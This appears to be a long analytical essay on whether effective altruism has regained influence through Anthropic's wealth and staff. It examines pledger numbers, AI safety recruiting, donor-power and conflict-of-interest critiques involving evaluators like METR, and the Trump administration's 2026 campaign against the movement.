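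Dario Amodei's statement is easier to defend than Daniela Amodei's. The movement has no membership list, so whether he belongs is largely for him to say, and a pledge he signed in 2010 doesn't settle what he thinks now. Daniela began donating to GiveWell in her twenties, which makes it harder to accept that she knew little about effective altruism. In a later interview she compared her position to sharing parts of a political ideology without having a political affiliation, which fits the record better. Ben Mann, another founder, was once much more open. In 2019 he published a blog post explaining why he now identified as an effective altruist, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer covers AI and gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving).

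An Anthropic employee who identifies with effective altruism replied to burner2 that the company was far closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but far less close than the movement's own organisations. The employee added that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people associated with effective altruism.

The denials are weak evidence that the movement is shrinking, because after FTX any company with investors and customers to reassure had a reason to avoid the name, whatever its staff believed. But the denials may themselves harm the movement. Another commenter argued that if people take staff and funding from the movement without acknowledging the benefit, others will contribute too little to it.

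### Sixty pledgers and 5,300 employees

Askell's remark seems more plausible given the size of Anthropic's staff. The roughly 60 pledgers equal about 1% of its 5,300 employees, and the actual share is lower because some pledgers have left. In March 2026 Transformer guessed that "dozens, if not hundreds" of employees had signed, and later counts are at the low end of that range.

The ratio can't show whether the movement has declined inside the company, because there is no earlier count to compare it with and hiring alone would lower it. Anthropic had 15 to 20 employees in its first months, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*. If all of the first 20 had signed and nobody hired since had done so, the share would have fallen from 100% to under 0.4% without anyone changing their mind.

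Pledgers are unusually common at Anthropic. About 11,500 people have signed the pledge worldwide, or roughly one in 700,000, compared with about one in 90 at Anthropic. Much of that gap comes from comparing well-paid Californians with the whole world's population, so other AI companies are a fairer comparison. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, which Transformer found was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Three were recruiters, so the company apparently still expected to find people worth hiring there.

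The profile in Big Technology says effective altruists made their early investments at a time "when the movement and company were close". The company has since grown much faster than the number of pledgers in it. But a small group can matter a lot if it includes founders, and The Economist's leader, as reprinted in the Hindustan Times, calls effective altruists "not numerous" but still treats them as a political force.

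### Recruiting without the philosophy

The case for a real separation is stronger among people now entering AI safety. Someone who joined the field in 2016 had probably met effective altruism or the rationalists first, because hardly anyone else was interested. Today there are courses and fellowships for people who come because they are worried about AI. Abi Olvera, who has worked in both AI safety and effective altruism, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that many join for that reason alone and that AI safety is in practice becoming a separate movement. Olvera adds that many people in the field would rather not be called "AI safety" either.

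AI safety groups often displace effective altruism groups at universities too, according to MacAskill (2025) in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. MacAskill also notes that a technical safety researcher at some employers could now start on around $1 million a year, including equity, for high-status work. Such jobs can attract people who aren't moved by Singer's drowning-child argument for helping strangers.

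Part of this was deliberate. In June 2022, five months before FTX collapsed, Claire Zabel proposed on the forum that people recruiting for work on extinction risk should talk more about the risks and less about effective altruism. Matt Reardon, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, has since explained that an AI safety group that needs someone to balance its books can offer a decent salary and say that AI might be dangerous, without first taking that person through global poverty, animal welfare and the probability of nuclear war. Reardon thinks this was a worthwhile experiment, but that after FTX collapsed it became "the only lifeboat in a storm" and nearly everyone adopted it.

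Prominent people in AI safety are less independent of effective altruism than the field as a whole. MacAskill quotes a list by Caleb Parikh of prominent people in AI safety who have written on the forum and whom Parikh considers at least close to effective altruism. It includes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR. Writing on the forum is weak evidence of belonging to the movement, and Yudkowsky, who is also on the list, had his own movement. Even so, effective altruism is much better represented among people who joined the field early than in the field as a whole, a pattern similar to Anthropic's.

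The argument is weakest on funding. AI companies now pay for a lot of safety research, and Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for non-profits that review the companies' safety claims, since many of the employees mix socially with people in AI safety. Those donations might never pass through an effective altruism organisation, but most of them have not been made yet. Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving, which grew out of the movement, more than tripled its grants for technical safety research in 2025. For now, AI safety depends on effective altruism more for charitable money than for recruits.

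### Whether the poverty work has lost its place

Some early members think the movement has abandoned what made it worth joining. *The sad decline of effective altruism* is by one of the first people to take the pledge, who came across Giving What We Can as a Facebook group in the late 2000s and later helped run a university group. The author recalls a humble movement concerned mainly with the world's poorest people. It then moved on to longtermism and artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as an expert), which the author thinks are more fun to talk about than poverty. The author also complains of luxury, citing an abbey that Effective Ventures bought for about $20 million as a conference venue and later put up for sale at a large loss.

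The author makes an exception for GiveWell, whose standards seem as high as ever. This is a big exception, because GiveWell raised a record amount in 2025 and receives much of the movement's money for fighting poverty. The complaint describes what members talk about and admire better than it describes what they fund.

In a similar argument under Reardon's post, one member said that funding for projects outside AI had dried up. Another replied that the movement's animal welfare fund had raised over $10 million in a year and was aiming for $20 million, and that only ten of the 148 jobs one careers site had listed in four days were explicitly in AI safety. The first member admitted exaggerating but maintained that people who work outside AI now spend conferences talking to people who can rarely help them, some of whom look down on their work.

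The member's best example was Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works. Its predecessor paid dozens of doctoral students from different fields to spend a month in Oxford studying how to do the most good. Forethought studies the arrival of superintelligent AI, mostly with its own staff. The member asked why anyone who works on something else should take part if the movement has decided that the answer is AI safety.

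Robinson told AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment, but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has received more money than AI for many years. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the poverty work has gone, but it does little to address the conference member's complaint about emphasis. It also makes a comeback harder to prove, because if effective altruism is not AI safety, the success of AI safety can't simply count as effective altruism's own.

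Olvera attributes the problem to which parts of the movement get public attention. Much of its work, such as campaigns against lead paint and the pesticides most often used in suicides, attracts little. Even in AI safety, according to Olvera, most people work on concrete problems such as computer chips and cybersecurity. The public hears mainly from one wing, which thinks AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity. Olvera suspects that many in that wing privately think the risk is smaller and project certainty to get people to act.

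This would explain how the movement could be healthy while outsiders see only the AI part. But the evidence comes mostly from Olvera's own circle, and people who work on chips and cybersecurity may not be representative of what the rest believe. MacAskill does not speak for the most pessimistic wing, since he found the arguments in its best-known book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disappointing.

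### MacAskill's third way

MacAskill has taken the idea of decline more seriously than most of the movement's leaders. In an October 2025 essay, which began as a memo for a meeting of the movement's organisers, he rejects two views he kept hearing. The first is that effective altruism is a legacy movement that will fade away, and that this is fine. He heard this mostly from people deeply involved in AI safety, who felt that the movement had helped them find the key problem of our time and that they could now just work on it. The second is that effective altruism should return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He thought some people meant this when they talked about putting principles first.

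MacAskill wants the movement to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, which he thinks involves much more than keeping AI systems under control. His list includes:

- how AI systems should behave, and when they should refuse an instruction
- whether they can suffer, and what rights they should have
- AI that persuades people or damages their ability to find out what is true
- small groups using AI to seize power
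- who should govern space

Global health, farm animals, AI safety and pandemics would stay. He suggests that at least 30% of introductory courses and perhaps half of online debate should go to the new subjects. For now, about 15% of members would work on causes outside the traditional ones, and later 30% or more would.

His main argument is that the new areas are neglected. AI safety has fellowships and high salaries to draw people in, whereas hardly anyone is training people to prevent an AI-assisted coup. The new areas also suit people who can change their minds quickly and don't mind working on something that sounds odd, and he thinks effective altruists are unusually good at both. His main caution is that these areas have too few organisations and fellowships to take in many people yet, which he says reminds him of work on AI takeover around 2014. He therefore expects most people to follow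 other careers for now and switch when the areas are ready.

MacAskill also argues that a typical member of a university group is about 20 and needs perhaps three years to become useful in AI safety. Someone who joined in 2025 would start to contribute in 2028, which leaves only a few years if AGI arrives when MacAskill expects and almost none if it comes sooner. He adds that many of the other problems will still matter after alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) has succeeded or failed. He admits there is a strong case on the other side, since interest in AI safety is booming and a campus with only an effective altruism group may miss it.

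In the essay, MacAskill also calls the movement "intellectually adrift" and the forum "pretty underwhelming", and says that most of its leading thinkers seem to have abandoned it. He blames a "PR mentality" after FTX, when people asked what was good for the brand instead of what was true. He thinks this focus on the brand mainly made online debate wither and convinced more people that the movement was finished.

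Since he had every reason to want the opposite, that is good evidence of a decline in ideas, though not in numbers. In the same essay he says that the effort to grow had been "pretty successful", which agrees with CEA's figures for 2025, and that he expects billions of dollars in new donations. He doubts whether the movement will know how to use the people and money.

Nick Laing replied on the forum that this gave too much weight to new ideas. He argued that a movement can do a lot of good even in an intellectually dull period, and pointed to record fundraising at GiveWell and progress against factory farming. MacAskill answered that doing a lot of good is not the same as doing the most good, and that if the world is about to change faster than it has for centuries, the priorities of 2015 are unlikely to still be right. He also warned that movements tend to get stuck on old positions, as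 he thinks environmentalists did in opposing nuclear power.

The early pledger in *The sad decline of effective altruism* objects more harshly, seeing "AGI preparedness" as AI safety under a new name with some strange additions. The pledger argues that if AGI turns out well, it can write better space law than we can, and if it turns out badly, no law will help, so we should work only on making it turn out well. This is a fair challenge to work on space law, but it is much less convincing about coups, because a general with an obedient AI could seize power even if the technology worked exactly as its makers intended.

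### Reviving the groups

In the spring of 2026 Reardon announced a project to rebuild in-person effective altruism groups and was looking for a co-founder. Reardon saw the mood of early 2022 returning, with another successful start-up whose founders had promised to give away most of their wealth, though this one "hems and haws" about its relationship to the movement.

Reardon values the groups for the kind of people they produce. Many of the people Reardon most admires in AI safety started by wanting to do good, read Singer, argued over abstract questions and formed their own view of the world. That left them able to make decisions when nobody could tell them what to do. A field that hires people straight into narrow research jobs will get competent staff, but not many who could notice that the whole field had made a mistake.

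One commenter doubted that the groups could still work, because it is hard to design a course or event for a potential audience in which half think AI is the biggest thing happening in the world and half think it is hype. Reardon replied that people should come to effective altruism to form their view of the world, and that disagreement is what makes it useful. That may have been easier when AI was one speculative cause among several. Another member argued that a movement can't care more about its methods than its conclusions for long while treating AI safety as a settled conclusion.

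### How to tell the two accounts apart

Most of the evidence so far fits both the claim that effective altruism has regained influence and the claim that only AI safety has grown. A safety researcher who used to run an effective altruism student group could be counted as a success for the movement or as someone who left it. A gift from an Anthropic engineer to an AI safety charity doesn't settle the question either, because an engineer who had never heard of effective altruism might make the same gift after a few years in the industry.

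How people who came to AI after 2022 give their money would help show whether effective altruism has recovered. If it has, a fair number of them should adopt the movement's habits along with the worry about AI. They would sign the pledge after starting work at a lab, compare causes before giving, and send some of the money to problems unrelated to their jobs, such as malaria or caged hens. If AI safety has instead grown without the movement, they would give to AI groups or to their old universities, and most pledgers in the labs would have signed years ago.

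An easy first check would be to compare when Anthropic's pledgers signed with when they joined the company. The fellowships could also ask applicants how they first became interested in AI safety. Donations would be stronger evidence, once employees are free to sell or give away their shares.

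## The objection that AI wealth gives a few donors too much power

Some critics accept that effective altruism has regained influence but object to who is funding it. On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the journalist Alex Shultz complained in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026) that the company now employed many new millionaires and billionaires who were effective altruists or close to it. The same day, the philosopher Kathleen Stock wondered in *Effective Altruism’s big payday* (2026) how much of the money these employees would find ethical reasons to spend on themselves. Émile Torres had warned two months earlier, in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), that the listing would send billions of dollars to the movement.

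These critics, and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis in The New Republic, make several complaints at once. They are easier to judge separately, because a good answer to one may not answer the others.

### Power without consent

The complaint about power would hold even if every donor were honest and well informed:

1. Very large gifts help decide what a society works on, such as which diseases researchers study and which AI policies have paid advocates.
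2. People should have some say in decisions of that size when they have to live with the results.
3. Nobody elects a donor, and the people affected can't remove one who chooses badly.
4. So a few donors should not have this power, whatever they use it for.

Careful calculation doesn't solve the problem, because it involves choices that evidence can't settle. Gyauch-Lewis gives the example of a fixed budget for cancer research, where more money goes to cancers that affect older adults if every life counts the same, but more goes to childhood cancers if years of life count. In philanthropy, the donor makes that choice.

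Gyauch-Lewis also imagines a programme that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners into work. A strict effective altruist could call it harmful, because the same money might save as many as eight lives if spent on bed nets. (At $3,000 a life, 80,000 Hours' figure for the cheapest programmes, it would save about three.) The former prisoners and their neighbours would have no say in that decision.

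Shultz cites an example that The New York Times found in a 2010 GiveWell blog post, in which Dario Amodei was deciding where to give $10,000. He leaned towards a tuberculosis charity over one that vaccinated African children, because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. He later changed his mind. Shultz finds it unbecoming to put numbers on lives. But anyone choosing between those charities has to weigh adults against infants somehow, and Amodei did so where other people could argue with him. Such judgements become more troubling when they are made privately and direct billions of dollars.

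Anthropic's founders can also donate all but one of their shares without losing control of the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the seven of them jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on key company matters. Anthropic has separately promised 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund". Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, pointed out in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the fund is a limited liability company, not a foundation. A foundation must give away 5% of its assets each year, but this fund doesn't have to give anything away, and Anthropic could take the money back.

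The usual reply is that a founder who kept all the money would have just as much power and be no more accountable. Shultz partly concedes the point by asking how the movement's giving differs from other rich people's pet causes. If it doesn't differ, the objection is a reason to tax large fortunes or regulate foundations, and has little to do with effective altruism in particular.

This reply works better for bed nets than for AI. A family can decline to use a free net, but nobody can opt out of an AI law that a well-funded group helped to pass. The money for AI safety is also unusually concentrated. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes Open Philanthropy as the main grantmaker for work on extreme AI risks, with $330 million in grants by 2023. It portrays the field as an elite-led project, unlike the mass movements for the climate and animal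 welfare. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share" of the funding, and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. Transformer notes that this will work only if Anthropic's employees don't leave their giving decisions to Coefficient.

### An excuse for getting rich

The complaint about motives starts from earning to give. Effective altruists judge a career largely by its results, and a fortune given to good charities does a lot of good, so a lucrative job can seem justified even if the work does some harm. But the person deciding whether the job is justified gets rich if they decide it is, and usually nobody else checks their reasoning. The critics conclude that earning to give will end up excusing people who simply want money.

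Gyauch-Lewis calls the result a "moral permission structure". Torres points out that MacAskill has written about working for "immoral organizations" in order to give more. Stock adds that a donor can justify even mansions and expensive restaurants by arguing that they attract other rich people to the cause. Townhall's *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026) reports that Bankman-Fried answered "Yeah" when a reporter asked him, days after FTX collapsed, whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front.

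80,000 Hours advises against taking harmful jobs in order to donate, and MacAskill told Mounk that people confuse the movement's basic ideas with more controversial ones such as utilitarianism. If Bankman-Fried's answer was honest, it also suggests that the philosophy didn't lead him astray, because he never really believed it. But people can use a belief as cover without holding it, so this doesn't fully answer the critics.

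The rule against harmful jobs is also hard to apply to AI, because effective altruists disagree about whether working at Anthropic raises or lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Employees with valuable shares have a strong reason to accept that it lowers the risk, because then they can stay.

Giving most of the money away weakens that motive without removing it. Townhall values the founders' pledge of 80% of their equity at more than $100 billion on paper, which would still leave them an average of more than $3.5 billion each. Some evidence suggests that the staff are sincere. Stock cites a former employee who remembers being asked at his job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said he would, but resigned before he received any. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of the movement, told Transformer that he trusts Anthropic's employees to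 keep most of their promises. Most of them therefore don't seem to be driven mainly by greed, but they could still misjudge a company that has made them rich.

### How lab money could weaken oversight

The complaint about bias is the most serious for AI safety, because it concerns the people who check on AI companies. Members of the movement have described the problem on their own forum as a loop:

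1. Concern about AI led effective altruists to work at the labs.
2. Some labs became extremely valuable, and employees with shares became rich.
3. Many of these employees will give to AI safety groups, including some that assess the labs.
4. A group that relies on such gifts has a reason to avoid findings that would hurt the labs.
5. So oversight of AI will be weaker than it looks, even if everyone involved is honest.

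AI labs hired people from the movement, and some of those employees are now rich, but they have yet to make most of the expected gifts. The main dispute is whether the gifts would change what safety groups find and publish. A similar problem arises when a drug company funds the institute that tests its drugs. Even if the drugs are generally good, the institute may find it harder to report a bad one.

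Donors are least likely to exert influence through open pressure, since hundreds of separate donors would struggle to threaten a charity together. Their choice of which groups to fund could matter more, even if they never told anyone what to write. Donors support work that seems sensible to them, and someone who has spent years at a lab is unlikely to think it should close. Groups that help the labs manage risks could then hire more people and publish more, while groups that want to stop the labs stay small.

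Transformer expects little of the money to reach PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, or Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But Coefficient's staff may just think her campaign is ineffective, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Elmore's would become more likely if donors who worry about AI but own no AI shares were much more generous to PauseAI.

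### Where the money has gone, and the rules on taking it

The clearest documented case involves a company's own money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took funding from OpenAI for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) describes the backlash when the funding became public. OpenAI had reported a score on the test for its o3 model, which Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed was legitimate, but he said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation. Even if the score was right, people who had relied on the test had good reason to want to know who paid for it.

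Epoch AI openly accepts money from the labs. Its *Support us* page lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024.

According to Transformer, Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and its employees gave $401,250 to campaigns for four politicians. This money bought political influence, but it supported rules that would bind the labs. It is therefore poor evidence that lab money makes advocates lenient toward labs, unless the rules turn out to suit Anthropic better than its rivals.

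METR is the hardest test of the loop because it assesses the labs directly, and its rules on donations have become stricter. Barnes, its founder, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. By March 2026, METR had told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier labs.

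That wording may still allow METR to receive some of the money indirectly. METR's supporters include the Astralis Foundation and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, and Transformer names both organisations as likely to receive money from Anthropic employees. If an employee gives to a pooled fund and its staff then choose METR, the employee hasn't directed the gift. METR could close this gap by asking such funds to keep lab employees' money separate.

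Other groups have looser rules or no published ones. Transformer found no published policy on gifts from lab employees at the Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These groups may still turn such gifts down, but donors and readers have no way to know.

Refusing money also does not remove personal ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the job and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

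Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. This makes it harder for Anthropic to suppress a bad finding, but METR still needs the company's cooperation to get access.

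*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes one METR review as questioning the methods behind a risk report but agreeing that the risk was low. Either an independent evaluator or a friendly one could have reached that conclusion. It would be better evidence of METR's independence if METR found a serious danger that Anthropic had denied and published the finding over the company's objections.

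### The Moskovitz and Tuna stake

Kevin Bass (2026), who writes on Substack, made a more sweeping version of the charge in a September post on X that drew nearly 5 million views. He wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" because the foundation behind METR's funders owned a huge stake in the company.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes's reporting that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated that it could be as much as 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them "no personal benefit".

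The transfer removes the simplest conflict of interest, since Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer get richer from these shares. But their foundation will have more to give if Anthropic does well, so its advisers and the groups that hope for its grants still have a reason to want the company to succeed. Alexander Berger has replied that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving, but Coefficient gets most of its money from the same couple, so the conflict remains. The foundation could largely end the conflict by selling the shares and buying assets unrelated to AI, although charities would then miss out on any further rise in the shares' value.

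Bass's claim that METR would collapse without Anthropic's shares is much weaker. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Its published list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the AI Security Institute. The list isn't complete, but it includes neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, so it doesn't support Bass's claim.

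Bass also accused the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, and the accusation fits Tarbell better. Tarbell refuses money from frontier labs and their employees, but its rule doesn't cover a foundation that owns shares in the labs, and Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says that donors have no control over its journalism. Transformer has still covered the subject, publishing Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and disclosing its own funding in the same article.

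### Whether safety-minded labs sped up the race

Bias would do the most harm if it affected people's views on whether labs such as Anthropic should exist. Anyone who owns shares in such a lab has a financial reason to think it should. Yet some people in AI safety think founding these labs was a mistake because it brought dangerous AI closer.

The history offers some support for this objection. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the first investor in the first company that openly set out to build AGI. Donors close to the movement later backed OpenAI and Anthropic.

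Defenders reply that other people would have built the technology anyway. Effective altruists usually judge a grant by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. If ten other teams are already doing the same research, funding an eleventh may change very little. On this view, OpenAI would have raised Open Philanthropy's $30 million elsewhere or started its next fundraising round slightly earlier, and the grant's main effect was to give the funder a voice in how the company handled safety.

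That argument is convincing for OpenAI, whose backers included some of the richest people in technology. It is weaker for DeepMind, because a first investor is harder to replace than one more donor, and for Anthropic, whose founders had rare skills and built one of the leading labs. Even if someone else would eventually have built equally capable systems, they might have taken longer, and a delay of a year or two would matter a great deal if safety research needs the time.

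The defenders' case also depends on Anthropic improving AI safety a lot while speeding up AI development only a little. Both could be true if rivals determined how fast AI advanced and Anthropic showed them how to be more careful. But this becomes harder to believe as Anthropic takes the lead.

In an exchange that thezvi reports, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and its retreat from promises to slow down unilaterally. Amodei answered with costly decisions the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting export controls. thezvi agrees that these cost Anthropic a lot. They are good evidence that the company will give up revenue for safety, but they don't show that Anthropic's existence has slowed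 the AI race.

Some people in the field have closed their own projects because the work might be harmful. Campos and Schiff cite Lightcone Infrastructure, which shut down one of its core programmes partly because it might have helped speed up AI.

The opposition became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

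The statement's signers are too mixed for it to measure opinion among effective altruists. But it shows that a prominent safety group was willing to attack Anthropic, whose employees may soon be among the field's largest donors. That counts against the idea that AI wealth has already silenced the safety movement. There could still be a slower effect, in which Anthropic's critics keep speaking but their organisations grow less than others.

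### One donor in 2022 and one industry now

The movement's new wealth is safer than Bankman-Fried's in that charities are unlikely to have to give it back. In 2022 many groups relied on a single donor, whose money came from a fraud, and some faced demands to return what they had received. Jeff Kaufman, the engineer who gave away half his Google salary, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of honestly earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Charities could still lose future gifts.

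Having many donors offers less protection when their fortunes can fall together, though. Suppose that each of ten donors has a 10% chance of losing their fortune. If their fortunes are unrelated, the chance that all ten lose everything is one in ten billion. If all ten fortunes are in the same company's shares, it is 10%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's founders, its employees and the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation all own shares in the company, and a fall in AI stocks would also hurt many other donors in the industry. The movement still has time to limit its dependence, since AI wealth probably paid for only a small part of its record funding in 2025.

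The risk that donations will distort judgement is greater than it was in 2022. Torres accuses MacAskill and others of repeating the claim that Bankman-Fried lived modestly when he had a $35 million penthouse and a private jet. Whether or not they knew better, they had little incentive to look closely at someone who funded so much of their work. Few of the groups he funded were responsible for checking a cryptocurrency exchange, but an AI safety group that avoided looking closely at its donors' employer would be failing at its main job.

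## The Trump administration's case against the movement

The Trump administration's main objection to effective altruists is that they want to slow down American AI, though it also has its own complaints about rich donors and unelected experts. In September 2026, officials at the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, began attacking the movement in public, and a memo against it circulated in the White House.

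### From a contract dispute to a slogan

Gyauch-Lewis writes in The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that a "seemingly unprompted" post from the department started the conflict. But the conflict had been building for most of a year. Roytburg (2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI and crypto czar, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy effective altruists.

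The administration's dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called Dario Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", and Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's tools, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* recounts.

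In a post on 27 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and of trying to strong-arm the military. *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) reproduces the post, which also contains his jibe about "defective altruism". Later coverage often quotes these remarks alongside the September slogans, but Hegseth made them more than six months earlier, and they concern a contract.

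The September campaign followed a public warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a post saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed with him. On 14 September Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The same day he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The whole thing is a hoax."

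By Tuesday an X account belonging to Michael's office had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). On Thursday Gold reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy (*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, 2026). Michael later spoke of "extinction, death-cult-like philosophies" and of the money their promoters were spending in Washington, according to Mother Jones (*The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained*, 2026).

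The memo became public on 24 September, when Curi and Caputo reported that it had been circulating in the White House that week. A Trump political adviser who does not work there wrote it, though people often call it a White House memo. The adviser accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". One part, headed "The Anthropic knot", set out the Amodeis' ties to effective altruism. The memo was openly partisan, with a title that described it as opposition research.

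### What the administration had to lose

The dispute was mainly about regulation. In May Sacks had persuaded Trump to scrap an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were unhappy and later got Trump to sign a slimmed-down version. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* describes officials meeting almost daily to discuss further safeguards, while Sacks, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta urged Trump to keep regulation light. The case against the movement therefore comes from one side of a divided administration. Some of the people making it would profit if they won, including Sacks, whose venture firm owns stakes in many AI start-ups.

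Nolan and Forlini write that the resistance to rules reflected fears that China would catch up and that any slowdown could sink a stock market lifted by AI shares.

The dispute over military use had meanwhile reached the courts. Under two separate laws, the government had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets it keep a company's products out of defence contracts. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation". Criticism also came from the right. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) faulted officials for "flimsy" allegations and hostile posts.

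On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind this designation covers risks from "any person", not just threats from an "adversary" as in the California case, so the government didn't have to show that Anthropic meant harm. Anthropic was still challenging the ruling in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

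The government's win gives little support to Hegseth's account of the dispute. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order, which had nothing to do with the company's public advocacy on AI safety. On that reasoning, a supplier with no connection to effective altruism could have received the same order for refusing the same term.

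### Family and country before strangers

William Thibeau of the conservative Claremont Institute made the moral case in July, two months before the campaign, in an essay for the magazine Compact titled *Misanthropic Altruism*. The essay begins with a parent who cares more about a daughter's smile than a stranger's. Thibeau thinks that obligations grow out of such attachments, and that effective altruists treat the attachments as defects left over from evolution. He compares effective altruists to a bureaucrat who converts every good into a single unit, such as lives saved per dollar, and dismisses anyone who objects as unscientific.

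Many religious critics agree. WORLD's *Spreadsheet morality* argues from scripture and natural law that duties extend outwards from family to church to neighbour to stranger. Persuasion's *The Problem with Effective Altruism* recounts a story from Oxford about a prominent effective altruist who borrowed a classmate's toaster and never returned it. When she found it in his kitchen months later, covered in mould, he explained that he had run the numbers. The story is hearsay, but it illustrates the worry that someone who calculates everything can't be relied on to keep a promise.

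The argument is stronger for governments than for donors. Donors spend their own money, while officials spend money that other people handed over on the understanding that it would be used for them. A trustee who gave a child's inheritance to needier children would be stealing it, however much good it did. Longtermism makes the conflict worse. Thibeau cites an estimate of at least 10^58 possible future beings, human and digital. Taken literally, that estimate makes cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^49 worth a billion lives (10^58 × 10^-49 = 10^9), about three times the population of the United States. A government that reasoned this way could hardly put its citizens first.

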